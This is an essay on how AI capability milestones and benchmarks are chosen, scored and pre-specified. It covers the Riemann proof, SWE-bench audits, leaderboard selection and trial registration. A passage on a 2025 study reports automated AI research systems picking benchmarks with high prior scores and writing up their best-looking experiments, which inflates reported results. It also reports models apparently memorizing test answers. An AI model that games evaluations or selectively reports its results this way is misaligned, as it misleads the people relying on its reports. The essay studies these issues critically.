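# Choosing and Pre-Specifying Capability Milestones for Tracking AI Progress

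## Milestones, benchmarks and selection by preference

A *capability milestone* is a stated achievement by an AI system that people take as a sign of progress. One example is an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Forecasters, companies, governments and newspapers use milestones to judge how fast AI is advancing and how close it is to having effects that matter more than the milestone itself.

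The practice is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing found "thinking" too hard to define and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. He again declined to define it in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), and suggested calling the machines that pass his test "Grade A". That label leaves open whether the machines think, and few later milestones have been labelled as carefully.

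The people who choose milestones usually already hold a view about AI. *Selection by preference* means choosing, weighting or judging milestones so that they suit a conclusion already favoured, whether or not on purpose. Someone who expects rapid progress can make a long list of conjectures that AI has settled, while someone who expects little can make a long list of simple questions that AI gets wrong, and both lists may be accurate. The usual remedy is *pre-specification*, which means writing down, before anyone knows the results, what to measure, how to measure it and what will count. For example, a laboratory might write down in January which tasks it will run in December, how many attempts it will allow and what score will be a pass.

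### Benchmarks, proxies, indicators and resolution criteria

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known benchmark for programs that recognise images. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with removing the human judgement that Turing's test depended on. Nobody can test a system on every input it will receive in use, so a sample of tasks has to represent the rest.

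That makes most benchmarks proxies. A *proxy* is an easily measured task that stands in for the ability or effect of real interest, as the bar exam does for the practice of law. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which passed the exam although it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that a working lawyer needs. Exam questions are self-contained, which makes them easy to mark consistently but also allows solutions that transfer poorly to work with real clients.

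*Indicator* is a broader term for anything observable that people watch because they think it tracks something more important. It need not be a test. For example, open-source software projects keep public lists of requested fixes, and the share of completed fixes that AI made without human help would be an indicator of its usefulness to programmers. Second Thoughts, which credits David Glazer with the idea, expects this measure to be noisy and to lag behind the technology.

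*Resolution criteria* are the written conditions that settle a forecast question as yes, no or void. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. An AI result counts only if the system worked independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal published the proof.

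### The AI effect and its opposite

The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this in a saying that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his *CV*, Tesler corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation describes the shifting border of a research field, but Tesler was talking about how people see themselves. If they define humanity by its unique intelligence, they have to conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

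Second Thoughts describes the habit as a cycle. Someone proposes a test that seems to have no mechanical solution, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, they decide the test never required intelligence and look for another. This happened with chess once tree search proved to be enough.

There is some experimental evidence for this kind of reaction. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes work by the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. In a survey, 200 people saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others. About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or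 the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read the AI article gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give logic and the other shared attributes lower ratings, but they did not.

So the experiments support half of Tesler's saying. News of AI led people to value traits that machines lack, but not to stop counting the traits that machines have. The participants were also rating human nature, which is a different task from deciding whether a particular result counts as progress in AI.

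A case much closer to that decision came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers. Less than a week later, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of real creativity, since no AI has ever come up with a *question* on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. His sharper objection is that a mathematical question takes years to acquire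 that sort of prestige, and the best models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than one year, so no system could have met the new standard yet, however creative it was.

Still, people sometimes have good reason to revise a milestone. *Summits and Goalposts* compares this to reaching a false summit, since a capability that once looked sufficient for "reasoning" or "creativity" no longer looks so up close, and it is then too hasty to accuse people of moving the goalposts. For example, if chess was a poor proxy for reasoning, dropping it as a milestone corrected a mistake.

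In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and shareable among them, because its special value is that a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone. This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. But they also grant that mathematicians widely regard formal, machine-checkable proofs as a gold standard, and they suggest that the flood of such proofs from AI may lead the profession to articulate a new ideal. That ideal may well be better, but it cannot settle whether AI had met the milestone "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as people understood those words in October.

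The opposite habit is to announce whatever success has just occurred as though it had been the target all along. Before the proof, Anthropic published another of Claude's results in number theory. Someone had asked the model to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and the failed attempt produced the theorem as an unintended by-product. Anthropic disclosed this; otherwise, the theorem would have looked like the original goal.

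AI research produces many such by-products. Nguyen distinguishes confirmatory research, in which people state a prediction and then test it, from exploratory research, in which they start from something that works and see what they find. Nguyen finds that exploration dominates modern AI. Exploration is legitimate, but nobody can estimate a rate of progress from its discoveries without knowing how many attempts failed.

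Milestones worded loosely as "firsts" make this worse. The first published book of fiction by an AI, for example, could have been declared met as a milestone in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, written by a program named Racter, appeared. Second Thoughts regards the book as little more than a stunt that readers noticed only because a computer had written it.

### Three points at which preference enters

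People's preferences can influence which milestones they watch, how they score performance on them, and what they later accept as having met them. The Riemann proof gives an example of each.

In the six months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, AI had settled a string of well-known problems, but an observer could reasonably wonder whether those problems just happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

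The argument has force, because a target that has stayed the same for decades cannot have been chosen in response to recent news. The fixed target also let people see how surprised they were. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there are slow to update and that their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

However, the naming was less exact than it sounds. Williams traces the problem's standing among AI watchers partly to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. That story is about what a powerful system might do in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't establish that proving the hypothesis would measure a system's power, so the problem's fame is a weaker basis for a milestone than a written statement of what a proof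 would show.

The same choice is less visible with benchmarks. Nguyen cites the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared. A developer who tries several sets of tasks and publishes one can therefore change which method ranks first without altering any scores.

Scoring is more objective once everything is fixed, but someone still has to decide how many attempts a system gets, what tools it may use and how much human help is too much. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes steering the work to the right setting and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Forecasting questions differ in how they handle such shared work. The prediction market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had separate answers for an AI model, at 3%, and for a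 collaboration between humans and AI, at 20%. Metaculus' question has only the words "operating independently". That wording gives a judge little help in choosing between someone who wants the milestone met and points to Claude's part in the final stretch, and someone who doesn't and points to Alpöge's steering.

The Lean checkers had passed the proof by 21 November, but the market's criteria for acceptance also require peer review, publication in a prestigious journal and recognition by leading experts. The Clay Institute takes a similar position, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Formal verification alone does not satisfy its prize rules, and mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Because the institute is applying rules it already had, it is in a stronger position than a critic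 who writes a rule in response to a particular result, although "broadly accept" still leaves the judges a lot of discretion.

Even people who set out to write good milestones leave room for judges to decide by preference. Second Thoughts proposes new theorems or scientific discoveries by AI as a milestone, and sensibly excludes results that journals publish only for their novelty value. But it also excludes results that for some other reason "seem to be fluky", and a judge who dislikes the conclusion can nearly always call a result fluky.

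### A worked example with twenty benchmarks

Selecting benchmarks by their results can mislead even when every score is reported honestly. Suppose AI systems truly improve by 10 points a year on each of twenty benchmarks, so an accurate report would give the same figure for all of them. The observed gain on each benchmark is 10 points plus a measurement error. These errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points.

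Now a writer waits until the end of the year, looks at all twenty gains and reports the largest. To find what that writer will report on average, measure the errors in standard deviations. Any of the twenty can be the largest, and for an error of size x to be the largest the other nineteen must all fall below it. With φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) for the chance that one error falls below x, the expected maximum is

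E[max] = ∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^19 dx ≈ 1.87

An enthusiast who reports the largest gain will therefore report 10 + 4 × 1.87, or about 17.5 points, on average. A sceptic who reports the smallest gain will report 10 − 4 × 1.87, or about 2.5 points, on average. Both report real measurements, but the enthusiast's average figure is about seven times the sceptic's.

Chance can produce spurious breakthroughs in the same way. If any observed gain above 16.6 points counts as a breakthrough, then under these assumptions each benchmark has a 5% chance of crossing that line by luck each year. The chance that none of the twenty does so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one spurious breakthrough each year is about 64%. Both problems get worse as the list of benchmarks grows.

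| Benchmarks to choose from | Average of the best gain | Average of the worst gain | Chance of at least one spurious breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 50 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 92% |

Results on real benchmarks are correlated, since the same models take all of them and a good or bad year affects many at once. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best of twenty averages 15.3 instead of 17.5.

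If the writer tracks this year's winner again next year, its error will be a new random draw and its expected gain will be 10 points. Progress will seem to have dropped from 17.5 points to 10, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

Suppose instead that the writer names one benchmark in January and reports it in December whatever happens. The choice can't depend on the errors, because they don't exist yet. The expected error on the named benchmark is zero, so the report is unbiased, with an expected value of 10 + 4 × 0 = 10. The chance of a spurious breakthrough falls back to 5%.

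Committing to a single benchmark before the results are in removes the bias but not the noise. Its result will still fall between about 2 and 18 points in nineteen years out of twenty. A writer who commits in January to the average of all twenty benchmarks also gets an unbiased estimate of 10 points, but with a standard deviation of only 4/√20, or 0.9 points.

### What naming in advance leaves in place

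Naming a benchmark in advance does not correct for a badly chosen pool. Suppose that all twenty benchmarks test mathematics and programming, where systems gain 10 points a year, but half of the work people care about is in other areas, where they gain 2. The average gain across the work people care about is then 6 points a year, but every benchmark in the pool will show about 10, no matter who names it or how early. Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI could settle the hardest problems there while still struggling to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. One proof in one field cannot show which view is right, even if everybody had named it in advance.

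A *selection rule* is a written rule that determines which candidate milestones or benchmarks go into a set, for instance "every exam with more than 500 questions published since 2023". Such a rule can look impartial and still be biased if its writer has already seen the scores and applies it to those same years. The writer can try one cut-off after another until the rule admits the winners, which produces the 17.5 again despite the written procedure.

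Applying the rule only to future results keeps past luck from inflating the reported gain, but real differences between benchmarks persist. Suppose ten of the twenty benchmarks truly gain 14 points a year and the other ten gain 6, so that the pool still averages 10, with the same measurement error as before. Someone who picks the benchmark with the largest gain last year will almost certainly choose one of the faster ten, and its gain next year will average close to 14. Even though the writer named the benchmark in advance, its gain will overstate average progress across the pool by about 4 points.

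People can also make many predictions and later show only the ones that came true. Häggström recalls telling a seminar in September 2025 that AI was more likely than a human to settle the Riemann hypothesis. There is a video of the seminar, and the prediction was a good one. It would be stronger evidence of foresight if it came with a list of all his other forecasts from that year. For the same reason, medical researchers, who register their trials before they begin, also have to care about trials that go unreported.

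Four questions apply to any milestone: who chose it, what they fixed, when they fixed it, and who judged the result. No single body chose the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI; it gradually became one because it was famous. Bernhard Riemann fixed the mathematical statement in 1859, long before anyone had reason to bias it for or against a machine, but nobody specified as carefully how much human help was allowed or what a proof would imply about AI in general. The proof checkers accepted the proof within a day, but the Clay Institute is still waiting for mathematicians to understand it.

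## How chess, ImageNet and SWE-bench came to count

The Riemann hypothesis became a test of AI because it was already famous. Chess was famous too, and people could measure small improvements even in a weak chess program, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gained its standing through a yearly competition. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, did so because AI companies reported their scores on it when they announced new models.

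### Chess as a proxy for reasoning

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gave four reasons for choosing chess. The rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, its separate moves suit a digital computer, and people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. Shannon added that if a machine played well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking. The second response later became known as the AI effect.

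Chess also became a milestone partly because of its prestige. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. People saw skill at chess as a sign of general intellect in humans, but nobody yet knew whether it would be one in a machine.

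Chess programs could enter tournaments and earn a rating based on their results against rated opponents, so progress was visible decades before a machine could challenge the world champion. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning champion in a match. IBM's Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996, beat him by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, and won its designers the prize. Kasparov suspected that someone had intervened during a game, but the match had a clear winner.

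Nobody had specified in advance what Deep Blue's victory would show about reasoning. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips and could only play chess. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that chess programming had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. People had picked chess as a measure because it was convenient, and the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued in 2012 that this choice had pushed researchers towards deep tree search, because that method won games.

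### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, with 3.2 million images whose labels they had paid online workers to check. Most of its influence came from a competition that used part of it and ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested the programs on other images whose labels they kept secret. A program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as an error only if none matched the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because some photographs show several things at once.

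The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network that got 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. Many specialists in computer vision had regarded neural networks as a dead end. They could not say the Toronto group had picked a test that suited its network, because the organisers had chosen the images, the scoring rule and the deadline. Within a few years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

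Entrants could also test a program on the secret labels only twice a week, to stop teams from submitting repeatedly until they got a lucky score. In 2015 the organisers found that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used several accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, and barred the team for a year.

Even without cheating, a decade of work on one dataset might have produced programs that were good at ImageNet and little else. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new images with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Recht's team attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images, and found little sign that researchers had tuned their programs to the old test set. So ImageNet scores were better at predicting how programs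 would rank on new images than how accurate they would be.

ImageNet's best-known milestone is rather shaky. In 2015 newspapers reported that programs had passed "human level" at recognising images. That level was the 5.1% error rate of one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on the categories. A second person, who labelled far fewer, got 12% wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified and the companies' announcements

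Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects and starts from a bug report or request that a human programmer has already dealt with. The AI system gets the text of the request and the code as it was before the programmer changed it, and has to write its own change. It succeeds if the change passes tests it never sees, which check that the change solves the problem and hasn't broken anything else.

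Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one that a system could pass only by reproducing, word for word, a warning message that the request never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and threw out any task in which even one of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as it could and drawing the others at random.

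This selection rule was fairly good because it depended on the quality of the tasks and not on which company's model solved them. It still raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16% on the original tasks to 33.2% on the verified ones. To check whether it had merely kept the easy tasks, OpenAI compared results within bands of similar difficulty. Scores had risen there too, as they should if the discarded tasks were impossible. But fewer than 10% of the 500 verified tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, so the benchmark included few long tasks.

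The score also depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it open files, run code and try again. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. OpenAI had set the tasks and the tests, but each company could choose its own scaffold.

Even so, announcements of new models routinely reported scores on the benchmark, and forecasters began to predict them. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some of the tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the company found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

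The second reason is *contamination*, which means that a model has been trained on the test material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024, because the tasks come from public websites that companies use to train their models.

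Anthropic kept reporting the benchmark for at least some months. In a table drawn from the companies' documents, R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, with no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. A score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 59 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements or memorized the answers, or the auditors may have been too severe, but nobody can tell which from the score.

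By November, the emphasis had moved to other benchmarks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares the new model's coding with that of its rivals on FrontierSWE v2 and on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real project. Anthropic may well still run SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark is close to *saturation*, the point at which the best systems all score too high for it to separate them, so it is of little use to a company selling a new model. The research organisation Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page carries the label "Flawed".

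In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it as well and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, retracted the recommendation within the year because about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

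A suspicious reader could argue that OpenAI dropped these tests because it was losing on them, but other people found faults too. In June, R&D World's table had Mythos 5 at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

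The faults are real, but OpenAI decided to look for them only after seeing the scores. Its first audit also covered only tasks that its model had trouble with, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find ones that were too lenient. The second audit did look for lenient tests, and its human reviewers named them as the most common fault. A rule written in 2024, such as "we will audit a random 100 tasks once any model passes 70%", would have settled both the timing and the choice of tasks in advance.

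### Four studies of benchmark selection

Researchers had already studied how academics choose benchmarks by the time AI companies were choosing them for their announcements. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, tracked dataset use from 2015 to 2020 with records from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to the datasets they used. Within most research communities, work concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, many of them borrowed from other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. A small number of organisations therefore had a large influence on what counted as progress.

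Papers with Code closed in 2025. A single general-purpose model is now tested on dozens of benchmarks, so the people who decide which scores to show have more influence over which benchmarks count than the people who make the datasets.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, examined how the choice of tasks affects a benchmark's rankings. One of its cases was SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that averages scores on eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the ranking using smaller sets of these tasks. For example, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and which system ranks first depends on the choice.

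Which model looks best still depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. In Anthropic's comparison for the November launch, one of its two new models led on 13 of 15 lines. Franzen points out that Anthropic chose the tests and that several lines had no score for Google's rival model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The effort settings also differed. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort level, while Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Fable scored slightly lower at its highest level, so the choice of effort level also affected the reported result. One response has been to merge many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes each one matter less.

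The scoring rule can also mislead. Around 2022, many researchers believed that large language models acquired some abilities suddenly once they reached a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that the jumps often came from the metric. It found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no credit for a nearly right answer.

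Suppose a correct answer has ten digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, and gets 10p digits right on average.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
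| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

A plot of the last column shows almost nothing and then a leap, while the middle column shows steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the leap became a smooth curve. They also produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

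This didn't settle whether all sudden gains are illusions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance level until a model's prediction error in training falls below a threshold, even with smoother metrics. The harsh metric is also sometimes the right one, since a bank transfer is useless if one digit in ten is wrong. A forecaster has to choose the metric before seeing the curve.

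*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Using about two million comparisons of 243 models, the paper shows that some companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. A company that submits 27 versions and publishes the best is in the same position as the writer with twenty benchmarks, except that readers can't see the other scores.

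Some companies could also learn more from the site than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the comparison data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. The Arena's operators disputed the charge of unfairness, saying that any company could submit models for private testing. That may be fair to the companies, but the best of 27 scores is still a biased estimate.

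### Automated researchers choosing from twenty benchmarks

AI systems now do research too, and they also have to choose what to test it on. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two such systems almost exactly the choice in the worked example. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that no system could know it from training, and built twenty benchmarks from it, graded from easiest to hardest. Each system had to choose four benchmarks. It saw only their random five-letter names, in a new random order each time, and the best previous score on each. Luo and colleagues had made up these scores and set them higher for the easier benchmarks.

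Agent Laboratory, the first system, made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four benchmarks on the list. It did not favour easy ones. Choosing four of the twenty benchmarks at random would give the first four only once in 4,845 runs on average. When Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores, the rate fell only slightly, to 79.6%.

The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy ones, but only when it could see the previous scores.

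| Previous scores | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Shown | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

This may not have been cheating, since the system had not yet run its own method on anything and a high previous score is harder to beat. It may just have treated high scores as a sign of a good benchmark. Either way, readers of the finished paper will see a higher accuracy than a fair sample of the twenty would have given.

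Both systems showed a more familiar bias when choosing which experiment to write up. They preferred the one with the best test results, even if its training and validation results were poor. Such choices are hard to detect from the final paper alone. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI reviewer only the final papers, it detected flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. A reviewer that also had the logs and code reached 74%. These systems are from 2025 and run on models that are now old, and newer ones may choose better. But keeping the logs takes little effort, and it would help in checking human researchers' work as well.

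### Tests built from what models get wrong

When a benchmark is saturated, the obvious remedy is to write questions that current models can't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Long Phan and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 2,500 questions by specialists in many academic fields. Before sending a question to human reviewers, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

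The first scores were therefore very low, with GPT-4o at around 3%. Phan and colleagues said this was partly by design, but the score is repeated more often than the explanation. The filter puts the models of the day near zero whatever their general ability, so later models are almost bound to score higher. By June 2026 Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools, according to R&D World. That is real progress on these questions, but the same models would have shown a smaller gain on a random sample of specialists' questions, because the old ones would have started higher.

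Selecting questions that a model fails also selects questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and that a model gets 90% of the other 970 right. It fails 97 good questions and all 30 bad ones. If the organisers keep only the questions it fails, the share of bad questions rises from 3% to 24%. Reviewers can remove some of these. This effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the SWE-bench tasks its model couldn't solve.

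In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They began with model failures that people had shared on social media. Each new question had to be simple and relatable, and have "shock value" if a leading model failed it. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants.

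The last condition still admits many questions that models nearly always get right. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts, so if every model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Accordingly, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Individual people working without tools answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved.

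The headline result uses a stricter metric, which counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four variants correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the family metric (63.0% against 92.4%). The gap widens because, as in the ten-digit example, every answer must be correct, and here there are sixteen. If errors were independent, the family scores would be even lower, at about 23% and 70%. The actual scores are higher because a model's errors tend to fall on the same few questions.

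Kelly and colleagues sensibly chose this metric because an unattended system has to be right every time. They acknowledge that they selected questions to expose blind spots, so the benchmark is not a sample of everyday requests. Sixteen of the eighteen models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so nobody wrote the questions to catch those models. But they used answers from tested models to check for faulty questions and to decide which variant to drop from each family, so the final selection was not independent of the models. New models can also share the weaknesses of old ones, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The benchmark is good evidence that models differ in consistency and that vision is their weak point. It can't support a claim like "the best AI fails one easy task in thirteen", because nobody knows how many easy tasks the selection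 excluded.

An enthusiast can therefore cite rising scores on the Last Exam, and a sceptic can cite models' failures on the First Exam. In both cases, the test makers looked for questions that models got wrong.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks can go wrong in many ways, but they prevent researchers from designing the tests by which their own new methods are judged. This is why the 2012 ImageNet result persuaded people who did not want to believe it.

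Shared tests also make errors easier to find. Nguyen says that open code and standard datasets help ideas spread and let other researchers quickly confirm or refute a result, although different implementations of the same method can still give noticeably different scores. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho traced much of machine learning's success to shared tests with public training data, hidden test data and a neutral referee. American government agencies had used such tests for speech recognition since the 1980s, partly to see whether the research they funded was making progress.

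The concentration that Koch and colleagues measured looks better in this light, since many groups working on one problem can build on each other's results. The value of that effort depends on how far the gains carry over to other problems. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested this for ImageNet in 2019 with 16 networks on 12 other image datasets, and found that networks that did better on ImageNet nearly always did better on the other datasets too. Deep Blue's skill at chess, by contrast, did not carry over to any other task.

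A shared test usually has to be kept partly secret to stay useful, so its users must trust whoever holds the secret part. Google has published 112 of the First Exam's 544 questions and withholds the rest so that companies can't train on them. It also ranks its own models on the benchmark and uses one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to mark the answers. OpenAI took the top two places, which eases concerns about favouritism, but outsiders can check the marking only on the published questions.

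## What trial registration in medicine shows about pre-specification

Medical researchers face a similar temptation to companies choosing benchmarks, which is to emphasize whichever results look best. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol, each at several dates, and its sponsor would like at least one of them to show a benefit. Since about 2000, laws and medical journals have increasingly required researchers to say in advance which result will determine whether the treatment worked. Psychologists later adopted a mostly voluntary version, called *preregistration*. Researchers in both fields have since checked whether this changes what their colleagues report.

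### The registry and the primary outcome

Before a trial starts, the researchers file an entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, created under a 1997 US law. The entry describes the trial's design and names the *primary outcome*, the main measure of whether the treatment works, such as death from any cause within five years. Other planned measures are secondary outcomes. The registry dates each version of the entry, so readers can compare the last version from before the trial began with the published paper.

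Researchers may change an outcome for good reasons. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which hundreds of journals endorse, they need only declare and explain the change. *Outcome switching* means changing an outcome without declaring it.

Medical papers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. As with the twenty benchmarks, the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely a useless drug is to look beneficial on at least one.

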